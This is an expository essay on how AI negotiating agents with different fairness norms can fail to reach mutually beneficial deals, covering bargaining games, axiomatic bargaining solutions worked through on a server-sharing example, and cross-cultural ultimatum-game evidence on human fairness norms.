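# Tolerant and strict fairness norms in bargaining between different AI agents

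## The problem of bargaining with an agent that has a different idea of fairness

Bargaining is how parties who can gain from working together decide how to split the gain. Companies have begun to leave some of it to AI agents. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large market to develop in which agents working for different people and organisations trade with one another. Agents from different builders may judge fairness by different rules, and as a result they can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both sides.

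Suppose two manufacturers buy the same component, each through a purchasing agent from a different software firm. Ordering together would get them a volume discount worth $100,000 in total, while ordering separately would save nothing. The larger company would buy four-fifths of the units, and its agent divides savings by volume, which gives $80,000 to the larger company and $20,000 to the smaller. The smaller company's agent divides savings equally, because neither company can get the discount alone. Both rules are reasonable, but the agents' claims of $80,000 and $50,000 add up to more than the total saving. If neither agent compromises, both companies pay the list price. The larger company then loses the $50,000 it would have saved under the equal split, and the smaller company loses the $20,000 it would have saved under the split by volume.

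### Basic terms

The mathematician John Nash, whose work founded the modern theory of bargaining, described a bargaining situation in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) as one in which two individuals can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". A *bargaining problem* is thus a situation in which several deals would benefit both sides, but the sides have opposed preferences among them. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it bargains for.

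The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if there is no deal. For the two manufacturers, it is zero each. If the smaller company had an *outside option*, such as a $30,000 rebate from another supplier, its agent would turn down $20,000 even if it did not care about fairness. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals in which neither side can do better without making the other worse off. Here it consists of every split that adds up to the full $100,000. A split of $40,000 each lies inside the frontier because it leaves $20,000 unclaimed.

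A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one deal, or one set of expected payoffs, from any bargaining problem. Economists have proposed several, which can pick different outcomes for the same problem. An agent's *fairness norm* is the rule it uses to judge whether a split is acceptable. The norm can be stated as a bargaining solution or in other ways, such as "split savings by volume."

An agent's *acceptance set* is the set of splits it will agree to. Let *x* be the larger company's share in thousands of dollars, so the smaller company gets 100 − *x*. If each agent treats its norm as a floor and takes anything better, the larger company's agent accepts when *x* is at least 80 and the smaller company's agent accepts when *x* is at most 50, so no split is acceptable to both. In general, if one side's floor is *a* and the other's is *b*, the acceptance sets overlap only when *a* + *b*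 is no more than 100. Without an overlap, negotiation cannot produce a deal. An overlap makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee that the agents will find one.

Both agents in the example are *strict agents*, which accept only splits that satisfy their own norm. A *tolerant agent* also accepts splits that satisfy other fairness norms. If the larger company's agent also accepted an equal split, its minimum share would drop from 80 to 50, and a 50–50 deal would become possible.

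### Two games with a pot of 100

Economists study these conflicts with two simple games. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a division of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a handbook page for economics students, likens this to the end of wage talks, when a firm makes its final contract offer to a union and a refusal can mean a costly strike.

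When two players split a pot of 100 in whole units and care only about their own payoffs, theorists solve the game backward, starting with the responder's choice. A responder offered 1 can have 1 or nothing, so it accepts, as it would any larger offer. Expecting this, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99. If the responder would accept even zero, the proposer keeps everything. This outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is still its best choice at every point the game might reach.

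If the responder announces that it will refuse anything under 40, a proposer that believes this does best to offer exactly 40. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only its own plan. Standard theory discards this equilibrium because the threat is not credible. If the proposer offered 1 anyway, the responder would get 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

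Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, give the same prediction and note that responders in experiments receive much closer to half. They also show that the prediction depends on who makes the final decision. In their "reverse" version, a proposer whose offer is refused may make a better one, and both shares must stay above zero. The predicted advantage then shifts to the responder, who should end up with 24 of 25 tokens.

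The argument that a responder's threat to refuse a low offer is empty assumes that the responder decides when the offer arrives, but a software agent's decision can be fixed in advance. If its principal has set a minimum of 40, the agent will refuse 39 however much it loses by refusing, and a selfish proposer who knows this will offer 40.

In the *Nash demand game*, as described in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020), two players simultaneously demand shares of a pot. Each receives its demand if the two demands are feasible together, and otherwise both receive the disagreement payoff of zero. If the pot is 100 and the players demand 60 and 40, the first would get nothing by raising its demand to 61 and would lose 1 by lowering it to 59. The second player can't gain by changing its demand either, so 60–40 is a Nash equilibrium. So are 50–50, 80–20 and 99–1. There are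 99 such splits in whole units that give both players something, and infinitely many if the pot is perfectly divisible. Both players demanding all 100 is also an equilibrium, even though both get nothing, because any positive demand by one player would still bring the total above 100.

Nash knew that the game had this many equilibria and proposed a way to select one. He smoothed the payoffs so that they fall steeply but continuously when the demands exceed the pot, instead of dropping to zero at once. As the smoothing shrinks, only the equilibrium that maximises the product of the two players' gains remains stable. In a pot of 100 with money as the payoff, that is 50–50. Duman and Trockel show that this result depends on the form of the smoothing. Nash's version yields an equal split because it already assumes that the two players are weighted equally. Giving one player more weight selects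 a different split, and every efficient split that leaves both players with something is selected by exactly one choice of weights.

The demand game doesn't resolve the purchasing agents' disagreement, because both 80–20 and 50–50 are equilibria. If one agent demands 80, expecting the first split, and the other demands 50, expecting the second, their demands total more than 100 and there is no deal.

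### Four reasons for no deal

Talks also fail for reasons other than fairness, and these failures need different remedies. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) failed to reach agreement in 330 of 1,080 bargaining trials. Those 330 trials may include several kinds of failure.

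*Normative disagreement* is a conflict between agents that want to cooperate but follow different fairness norms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and describes a hypothetical case in which two companies train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a norm. The paper's smallest example is a game in which two players each pick option B or option S. If both pick B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2. If they pick differently, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the total picks B, for a total of 5 rather than 4, while an agent that looks after the worse-off player picks S, which gives that player 2 rather than 1. When one agent of each kind plays, both get nothing, whichever of them is the first player.

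*Selfish defection* is different because the defector profits at the cooperator's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with typical payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The threat of punishment can deter such defection. In the game with B and S, nobody profits from a mismatch, so there is no temptation to deter, and punishment can do damage if an agent misreads the situation. Stastny and colleagues built a grid game that combined both problems and tested an agent that cooperates until it detects defection and then retaliates. The agent mistook some of its partner's moves for defection and retaliated, although the partner was following another impartial norm.

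Norms and self-interest are harder to separate than these games suggest. In the purchasing example, each agent's norm happens to favour its own principal. Stastny and colleagues offer a partial test: whether any impartial rule, one that gives the same verdict when the players swap places, would choose the outcome an agent insists on. If the two possible deals give the players 15 and 10, or 1 and 11, no such rule picks the second deal, so a second player who holds out for 11 is just being greedy. Both purchasing agents pass this sort of test. But the test doesn't reveal motive, and a principal could instruct its agent to hold whichever passing norm benefits the principal most.

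Hidden information can prevent a deal even between agents that agree on what is fair. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and can make one offer, while the seller's cost is either 20 or 80 with equal chance and only the seller knows which. An offer of 80 always succeeds and earns the buyer 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and earns 80 when it does, for an average of 40. The buyer therefore offers 20, and if the cost is 80, the trade fails even though it would have created a gain of 20.

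Hidden information does not always have this effect. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests language models in supply-chain bargaining with private information and compares them with a model in which rational agents settle within two rounds whenever there is anything to gain. Fairness conflicts can also arise without hidden information. The agents of Stastny and colleagues fully knew each other's payoffs, but those with different norms still did badly together.

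The remaining cause is *lack of skill*. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents information about what the other side wanted in a negotiation over several attributes. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early, but often conceded what the partner valued without asking for something they themselves valued in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Skill affects the terms as well as the chance of a deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. People represented by the stronger of two models completed about two more deals each. The stronger model also sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38.

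Nash's model assumes that bargainers are equally skilled and that each fully knows what the other wants, which rules out bluffs and mistakes as causes of refusal. Real negotiators meet neither condition, so a refusal that looks principled may be a bluff about costs or a mistake.

### How AI agents come to differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a platform of 38 games and finds that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. A company that updates its agent may therefore change how the agent bargains without meaning to.

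Training can produce differences even when nobody chose a norm. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with LOLA, a method in which each learner takes into account how its actions will change what the other learns. In a repeated version of the game with B and S, pairs that trained together cooperated, but different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs (*cross-play*, as opposed to *self-play* between agents that trained together), cooperation often failed. By contrast, agents from separate runs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate.

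The evidence is mixed on whether instructing agents to be fair or aggressive affects the outcome. In the driving experiments, pairs with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs in which both agents had aggressive objectives. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once it accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The settings were very different, and an agent in Anthropic's office marketplace could move on to another buyer, which may have reduced the effect of aggressive bargaining.

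Language also affects whether models accept an offer. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) changed only the language of an ultimatum game, keeping the rules, incentives and model settings constant, and acceptance rates were significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. It is hard to tell whether the models applied a different standard of fairness in those languages or just negotiated less competently, but a partner whose offer they refuse loses just as much either way.

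### The trade-off

A principal that knows its agent will meet such partners has to decide how many notions of fairness the agent should accept. If the larger manufacturer uses a strict agent, it gets $80,000 with any partner that accepts the volume rule and nothing with a partner that insists on halves. If it uses a tolerant agent that accepts either rule, it gets $50,000 with the partner that insists on halves. But if a partner that would have settled for $20,000 learns that insisting on halves works, it has a reason to insist too, whether or not it believes in equal division. An agent's *exploitability* is how far a partner can improve its own terms at the agent's expense by holding out or by misstating what it thinks is fair.

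A tolerant agent therefore reaches more deals, but a partner that holds out sets the terms. A strict agent gets better terms from partners that yield, but two strict agents with incompatible norms get nothing from each other. Stastny and colleagues found the same tradeoff in agents that could switch norms. An agent willing either to maximise the total payoff or to limit inequality ends up limiting inequality whenever its partner is willing only to do that.

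## How standard theories of bargaining choose different fair splits

Bargaining theory does not identify a single fair split that an agent could insist on and expect any reasonable partner to accept. Economists have looked for one since Nash's 1950 paper, mostly by listing properties, or *axioms*, that a fair rule should have and proving which rule has them all. Reasonable lists of axioms differ, so this work has produced several rules. The four best-known ones can give four different answers even in a simple problem.

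### Four ways to share a server

Suppose agents A and B can split 100 hours of server time if they agree on a division, and otherwise get none. An hour is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, and B has only enough work for 80 hours. Let A's payoff be *x* and B's be *y*. B needs 2*y* hours to earn *y*, so the possible deals are the nonnegative payoffs with *x* + 2*y* ≤ 100 and *y* ≤ 40. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the agents can't pay each other.

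The *utilitarian solution* maximises the total, *x* + *y*. Moving an hour from B to A always adds 0.5 to the total, so A gets the whole server and the split is (100, 0). Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, defended adding up payoffs this way. He argued that an impartial judge chooses as if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's place, and so prefers the highest average payoff. Someone with an even chance of being A or B would expect 50 from (100, 0) but only 37.5 from (50, 25).

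The *egalitarian solution* gives both sides the largest equal gain over disagreement. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement payoffs of A and B, it maximises the smaller of *x* − *d*₁ and *y* − *d*₂. Here *x* = *y* and 3*x* = 100, so the split is about (33.3, 33.3). B gets two-thirds of the hours because it needs them to earn as much as A. The usual rationale for equal gains is that neither side can gain anything without the other's consent. Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) supplied the axioms for this rule.

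The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the two gains, (*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂). When the agents use all 100 hours, the product is *y*(100 − 2*y*), which peaks at *y* = 25. The payoffs are then (50, 25), and each agent gets 50 hours. A small transfer of hours increases the product if it raises one agent's payoff by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. At (33.3, 33.3), B could give up 1% of its payoff and raise A's by 2%, so the product would rise. At (50, 25), giving up 1% of B's payoff raises A's by only 1%, so a further transfer would not increase the product.

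Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* starts from the most each side could get without leaving the other worse off than disagreement. Call these best payoffs *m*₁ and *m*₂; here they are 100 and 40. The rule picks the efficient split at which

(*x* − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*y* − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂),

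so that both sides get the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. In the example, *y* = 0.4*x*, which gives about (55.6, 22.2), or 55.6% of the best payoff for each.

| Solution | What it does | Payoffs (A, B) | Hours (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximises the total | (100, 0) | 100, 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equalises fractions of the best possible gain | (55.6, 22.2) | 55.6, 44.4 |
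| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | (50, 25) | 50, 50 |
| Egalitarian | Equalises gains | (33.3, 33.3) | 33.3, 66.7 |

### The axioms that separate them

Nash began with four axioms, including efficiency and symmetry. *Efficiency* requires a deal on the Pareto frontier. *Symmetry* requires equal payoffs when swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill.

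*Scale invariance* means that multiplying all of one side's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the deal. Nash measured payoffs in *utility*, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. If all of one person's numbers are doubled, they still represent the same preferences, so Nash thought the deal shouldn't change.

The remaining axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the choice to stay the same if some of the other deals become unavailable. Nash reasoned that if two people would choose a certain deal from a large set, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the others.

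Only the product rule satisfies all four, and the server example shows why. If we double B's payoffs, an hour is worth 1 to both agents. If we also ignore the limit on B's work, the problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require (50, 50). Restoring the limit removes only deals that give B more than 80 on the doubled scale, so by independence the choice remains (50, 50). Undoing the doubling gives (50, 25).

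Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected the independence axiom. Suppose B finds another 20 hours of work, which removes the cap on *y* and raises B's best payoff from 40 to 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky split moves from (55.6, 22.2) to (50, 25), while the Nash split stays at (50, 25). By Nash's reasoning, the new deals are irrelevant because the agents wouldn't have chosen them anyway. By the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, B has a claim to a larger payoff because it would now give up more by settling for 22.2.

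Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. Under this axiom, if new deals become possible and the most that one side could get stays the same, the other side must not end up worse off. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the proof that their rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance.

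Nash's rule violates individual monotonicity. With the cap back in place, suppose new software lets the agents run some jobs side by side. A split of (100, 20) becomes possible, along with any mixture of it and the old deals, while the best payoffs remain 100 and 40. The Nash split moves from (50, 25) to (90, 22.5), so B loses 2.5 because the server improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky split rises to about (69.2, 27.7), which benefits both agents.

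But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can also make someone worse off when the options improve. When B found more work, A's payoff fell from 55.6 to 50, although every earlier deal was still available. *Strong monotonicity* requires that additional deals never hurt anyone. The egalitarian solution satisfies this condition. Its payoffs stay at (33.3, 33.3) when B finds more work and rise to (36, 36) with the software upgrade. However, it is not scale invariant, since doubling B's payoffs changes the division from 33.3 and 66.7 hours to 50 hours each.

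The utilitarian rule lacks scale invariance and both kinds of monotonicity. For example, if a deal worth (70, 40) became possible, the rule would select it instead of (100, 0), and A's payoff would fall by 30.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
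| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

### Impartial norms can conflict

Suppose A insists on its Nash payoff of 50 and B insists on its egalitarian payoff of 33.3. Meeting both demands would take 50 + 66.7 = 116.7 hours. The server has only 100, so there is no deal and both agents get 0. Yet neither norm is biased towards A or B, because if the agents swapped work, so that A had the less valuable work, both norms would swap the payoffs.

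Agents that follow different rules can still reach a deal. If A followed the egalitarian rule and B followed Nash's, they would demand only 33.3 and 25 hours, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. With four rules for each agent, there are 16 combinations, of which four match and another six leave hours to spare. In the remaining six, each agent's own rule gives it more than its partner's rule would, so there is no deal. If builders picked among these rules at random, bargaining would therefore fail in 6 of 16 cases. It would fail every time if they picked whichever rule suited their own side, since A would follow the utilitarian rule and B the egalitarian one.

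Splitting the difference isn't neutral either. In the two-option game from Stastny and colleagues, tossing a fair coin between the cooperative outcomes, (4, 1) and (2, 2), gives average payoffs of (3, 1.5), which is the Nash solution. A compromise between two norms can thus be the outcome a third norm selects, and a strict agent has no more reason to accept it than the outcome of any other norm it doesn't follow.

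### Whether theory can settle the dispute

Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial rule supports equal treatment in a symmetric problem, provided that the agents can toss a coin when they need to. If B's hours were worth as much as A's and B had work for all of them, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all give each agent 50. The utilitarian rule would allow this split and any other that used all the hours.

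Side payments can make an asymmetric problem symmetric. Nash noted that when bargainers can pay each other, and money is a good measure of what each deal is worth to them, his solution gives both the same profit. If the server payoffs were in dollars, A could use all 100 hours, earn $100 and pay B $50. This deal would satisfy all four rules because it maximizes the total and splits the gains equally. B would also get more than any of the four rules would give it without payments. The dispute remains when agents can't transfer money or when money is a poor measure of what their principals want.

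Symmetry doesn't settle the split if the agents disagree about which facts matter. The two manufacturers' purchasing agents also face a symmetric problem, because either company could in principle receive any share of the saving. Three of the four rules recommend an equal split, but the larger company's agent relies on volumes, which don't appear in the payoffs. All four rules treat two negotiations as identical if they have the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point. Economists call this property *welfarism*, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to it. Theory therefore supports the smaller company's agent only on the assumption that volume is irrelevant, which is what the two agents disagree about.

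Theorists also disagree about whether one side's payoffs can be compared with the other's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views. On the first view, each side's payoffs express only its own preferences, so adding them to the other side's or making them equal is meaningless. That leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. On the second, payoffs have a common scale, such as willingness to pay, so the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions make sense. So does the *equal-loss solution*, under which both sides fall short of their best payoffs by the same amount. In the server problem it gives about (73.3, 13.3), a fifth answer. Settling whether payoffs are comparable would rule out some solutions but still leave more than one.

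The choice of scale can also change the result. If each hour were worth 1.5 to B instead of 0.5, the utilitarian rule would give B 80 hours instead of none, while the egalitarian rule would cut B's time from 66.7 hours to 40. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would leave the hours unchanged. Rachmilevitch cites Harsanyi's 1959 result that some rescaling always makes the Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions coincide. In the server example, doubling B's payoffs does this, and 50 hours each then satisfies all three rules. But agents that disagree about the split have the same reason to disagree about which scale to use.

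Every axiom that might decide between the rules is open to objection. Rachmilevitch defends scale invariance on moral grounds, arguing that nobody should get a better deal just because the other side cares less intensely about the outcome. But ignoring intensity also prevents an agent from giving more to a party in greater need. Rules based on utility can also penalise caution. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, and the candidate prefers a higher one. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate becomes more risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the Nash tariff falls to a third and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to 0.38. It is hard to see why a cautious country deserves less, and a candidate that hid its caution would get 0.5 again.

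The independence axiom has been controversial almost from the start. According to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022), Nash himself had misgivings about it by 1953. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that the removed deals may all favour the same side, in which case the choice should arguably change. The cap on B's work is such a case, since every deal it removes would give B more than 40 and A less than 20. Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative takes the removed deals into account, but it also rewards exaggeration. If B pretended to have work for all 100 hours, B's payoff would rise from 22.2 to 25.

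Symmetry is questionable when one side has more bargaining power, and dropping it allows the weighted versions of Nash's rule. Strong monotonicity can conflict with efficiency. If B had only 40 hours of work, the egalitarian split would be (20, 20), leaving 40 hours unused that A could use without making B worse off. Stastny and colleagues avoid this waste by restricting the egalitarian rule to efficient deals, which here gives an unequal split of (60, 20).

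One problem with the utilitarian rule is that it ignores the disagreement point, so it would still give B nothing if B could earn 10 elsewhere. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains that Harsanyi's original theorem allows some people's payoffs to count more than others', so an unweighted total needs a further assumption of equality. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a standard objection that adding up utilities supports utilitarianism only if they measure well-being.

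Adding more axioms won't settle which rule to use. Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies his four axioms, and it violates individual monotonicity, so no rule can satisfy all five. An agent's builder can use the theory to find out what a norm commits the agent to, but must still decide which axiom to give up.

### How many norms a reasonable agent should recognise

A reasonable agent should therefore recognise more than one norm. An agent that rejects every split except the Nash solution, for instance, treats the independence axiom as settled, although Nash had doubts about it. But a reasonable agent need not accept every split that some impartial rule supports. The utilitarian split leaves B with what it would get from no deal, so B's principal has no reason to want it. Harsanyi's argument applies to someone who doesn't know which side they will be on, and B's agent does know. The argument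 would have more force if the two agents expected to share many servers and to be in A's position about equally often.

Rachmilevitch suggests handling several legitimate but incompatible solutions by guaranteeing each side at least the lowest payoff that any of them would give it. If one side complains that it is getting too little, the other can point to a legitimate solution that would have given the complaining side no more. Suppose both agents recognise the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. A's minimum payoff is then 33.3 and B's is 22.2. Providing both takes 77.8 hours, which leaves 22.2 hours to bargain over.

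A deal is possible if the agents' lists share even one solution, because that solution meets both minimums. A longer list makes an overlap more likely, but each addition either lowers the agent's minimum or leaves it unchanged. The size of the reduction can differ widely between agents. If A recognises only the Nash solution, adding the egalitarian one reduces its minimum from 50 to 33.3. If B recognises only the Nash solution, adding Kalai-Smorodinsky reduces its minimum from 25 to 22.2, and adding the egalitarian solution doesn't lower it.

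## How much human fairness norms differ, and what the differences cost

Bargaining theory allows several fair splits, so an agent's builder also needs to know which ones real partners insist on. Most of the evidence comes from people playing the ultimatum game. For years nearly all the players were university students, who behaved much the same wherever economists tested them. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reported that the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less than students did and accepted almost any offer.

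### Fifteen small-scale societies

A group of anthropologists and economists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries to see whether the Machiguenga were an exception. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published the first results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) and a fuller account in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005). The players were foragers, herders and small farmers. A total of 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages.

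No society behaved entirely as the standard theory of selfish players predicts. Students offer 40% to 45% on average, and their most common offer is half. They refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Each society's most common offer fell between 15% and 50%.

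Responders differed at least as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although almost half were for 30% or less. The Aché of Paraguay also refused nothing, but that is weaker evidence of tolerance because nearly all Aché proposers offered at least 40%. Machiguenga responders refused only one of 21 offers, although more than three-quarters were below 30%. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less.

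The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused 18 of 55 offers, and they turned down offers above half about as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues connect this to local gift-giving. Someone who accepts a large gift there owes the giver, who may demand repayment at a bad time or in the form of political support, and an unpaid debt lowers the receiver's standing. People therefore often decline large unrequested gifts, and a very generous offer in the game may have looked like one. The two purchasing agents in the manufacturers' example would accept any split better than the one they think fair, but an Au responder can reject an offer for being too high as well as too low, so a proposer who raises an offer to win agreement can lose the deal.

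### What people offer and what they will accept

Refusals in the first study show only how responders treated the offers they happened to get. A second round of experiments, which Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) analyse in *Homo Æqualis*, avoided this problem. Each responder accepted or refused all eleven possible offers, from nothing to the whole pot in steps of 10%, before learning the real one, and the answers were binding. The researchers worked in 15 populations, including the Hadza, Tsimane and Au again. These are the averages for eight of them, as percentages of the pot:

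| Population | Offer | Lowest offer accepted | Highest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 51 | 37 | 83 |
| Accra, Ghana | 44 | 13 | 88 |
| Emory University students, US | 41 | 21 | 100 |
| Gusii, Kenya | 40 | 38 | 100 |
| Yasawa Island, Fiji | 40 | 6 | 95 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 27 | 7 | 100 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 26 | 25 | 100 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 25 | 30 | 100 |

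The Gusii and the Yasawans made the same average offer, but the lowest offer responders would accept averaged 38% among the Gusii and 6% among the Yasawans. A negotiator who infers a partner's minimum from the partner's own offers can therefore be badly wrong. A shared culture does not guarantee a deal either, since the average Maragoli offer was below the average Maragoli minimum.

Barr and colleagues tried to explain all this behaviour with a single trait, dislike of inequality. Let the pot be 1 and let *x* be the responder's share. In their model the responder values a deal at

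*x* − (*α*/4)(1 − 2*x*)²,

where 1 − 2*x* is the gap between the two shares and *α* measures how much the responder dislikes a gap. Refusing is worth zero, so the responder accepts any deal with a value of at least zero. If *α* is 4, the responder refuses offers below 25% and accepts the rest. If *α* is 12, the responder refuses offers below a third and also those above three-quarters. One number can thus produce both a floor and a ceiling, and most of the model's predictions held up across the 15 populations.

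The model fits the Yasawans badly. According to the formula, anyone who dislikes inequality at all should refuse an offer of zero. Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that over 70% of Yasawan responders would accept one, even though refusing would have cost them nothing. Yet the most common Yasawan offer was half the pot. Fear of refusal can't explain much of that generosity, since Yasawans gave 35% on average when the other player couldn't refuse, compared with 39% in the ultimatum game. They seem to have a norm of sharing without a norm of punishing those who don't share. Emory students gave 32% when the other player couldn't refuse and 41% when they could, so the threat of refusal probably mattered more to them.

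### Why some societies offer more

Average offers in the first study rose with two features of daily life. One was how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperation outside the close family. Machiguenga and Tsimane families, who produce nearly everything for themselves, ranked lowest on this measure, and Lamalera's whalers, who go to sea in crews of a dozen or more, ranked highest. The other was *market integration*, or how much people rely on buying, selling and working for wages. Henrich and colleagues calculated in 2001 that the two together explained 68% of the variance in average offers between societies. The figure fell to 47% in the 2005 analysis, which combined market integration with settlement size and political complexity and adjusted for the number of predictors.

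The researchers suggest that people who trade often get used to rules for dealing fairly with strangers, and that people who produce things together need ways to divide what they make. But they made the rankings themselves, by standing in a line and comparing the society each had studied with those studied by the researchers next to them. They also couldn't tell whether markets make people share more or whether people who share more are more likely to join markets. The market effect also didn't appear within one society, the Tsimane. Offers differed between Tsimane villages, but a village's distance from the nearest market town didn't predict its offers.

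Players often seemed to treat the game like a situation they already knew. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp, and they share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the game they made low offers and punished each other for them. Aché hunters leave their catch outside camp for others to find and divide, and Aché proposers were generous even though nobody refused an offer. Knowing only that a group forages therefore does little to predict which norm it will follow.

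A person's society is also a poor guide to what they will do. Differences between groups accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in smaller camps 27%, although people move freely between camps. Age, sex, wealth and education rarely helped predict offers. A negotiator who knew a partner's society would still have to find out what that partner would accept.

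### Students in different cities

University students differ much less from country to country. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, found somewhat lower offers in Jerusalem and Tokyo than in the other two cities. Responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo did not refuse more often, which suggests that both sides considered lower offers reasonable. When proposers and responders share a lower standard, they lose few deals. A proposer who applied the same standard in Pittsburgh might have lost more.

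*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders' behaviour differed between regions of the world but proposers' did not, so watching what people offer in a new market would not reveal the difference in what they refuse. Standard measures of national culture explained hardly any of the regional differences.

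The second round of field experiments also tested whether people would punish unfairness towards someone else. A bystander watched one player divide a pot with another, and could give up 10% of the pot's value to fine the first player 30% of it. Gusii bystanders typically fined anyone who gave away less than about 40%, while Hadza, Tsimane and Yasawan bystanders rarely fined anyone. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) found that populations that punished more also tended to give more. People in larger communities were more willing to punish, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of the project's book, *Experimenting with Social Norms*. One explanation is that strangers in a large settlement need enforceable norms to trade, whereas neighbours in a small one can rely on knowing each other.

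### From refusals to the best offer

A *rejection curve* gives the share of responders who refuse each possible offer. It also shows which offer would earn a proposer the most. If a fraction *a*(*x*) of responders accept an offer of *x* from a pot of 100, the proposer's expected income is

(100 − *x*) × *a*(*x*).

A proposer who raises an offer of *x* by 1 loses 1 in every deal that would have gone through anyway, but gains nearly 100 − *x* from each deal that the raise saves. The proposer should keep raising the offer until the losses outweigh the gains.

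Among the Emory students, the best offer was 30. About 84% of responders would accept it, so it earned the proposer an average of 59 (0.84 × 70). About 90% would accept 40, which earned an average of 54. Raising the offer from 30 to 40 cost the proposer 10 in the 84% of cases where 30 would have been enough, an average loss of 8.4, and earned 60 in only another 6% of cases, an average gain of 3.6. On Yasawa, the best offer was 10, which 85% of responders would accept and which earned an average of 77.

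No experiment has matched these two groups, so this is only an illustration. Suppose a proposer has learned from playing with Yasawans that offering 10 pays best, and then makes the same offer to Emory students. More than 40% of them refuse. The proposer's expected income drops from 77 to less than 54, and the responders average less than 6. If the proposer had offered 30, it would have averaged 59 and the responders 25. Together the two sides get less than 60 of the 100 available, compared with 84 at the higher offer.

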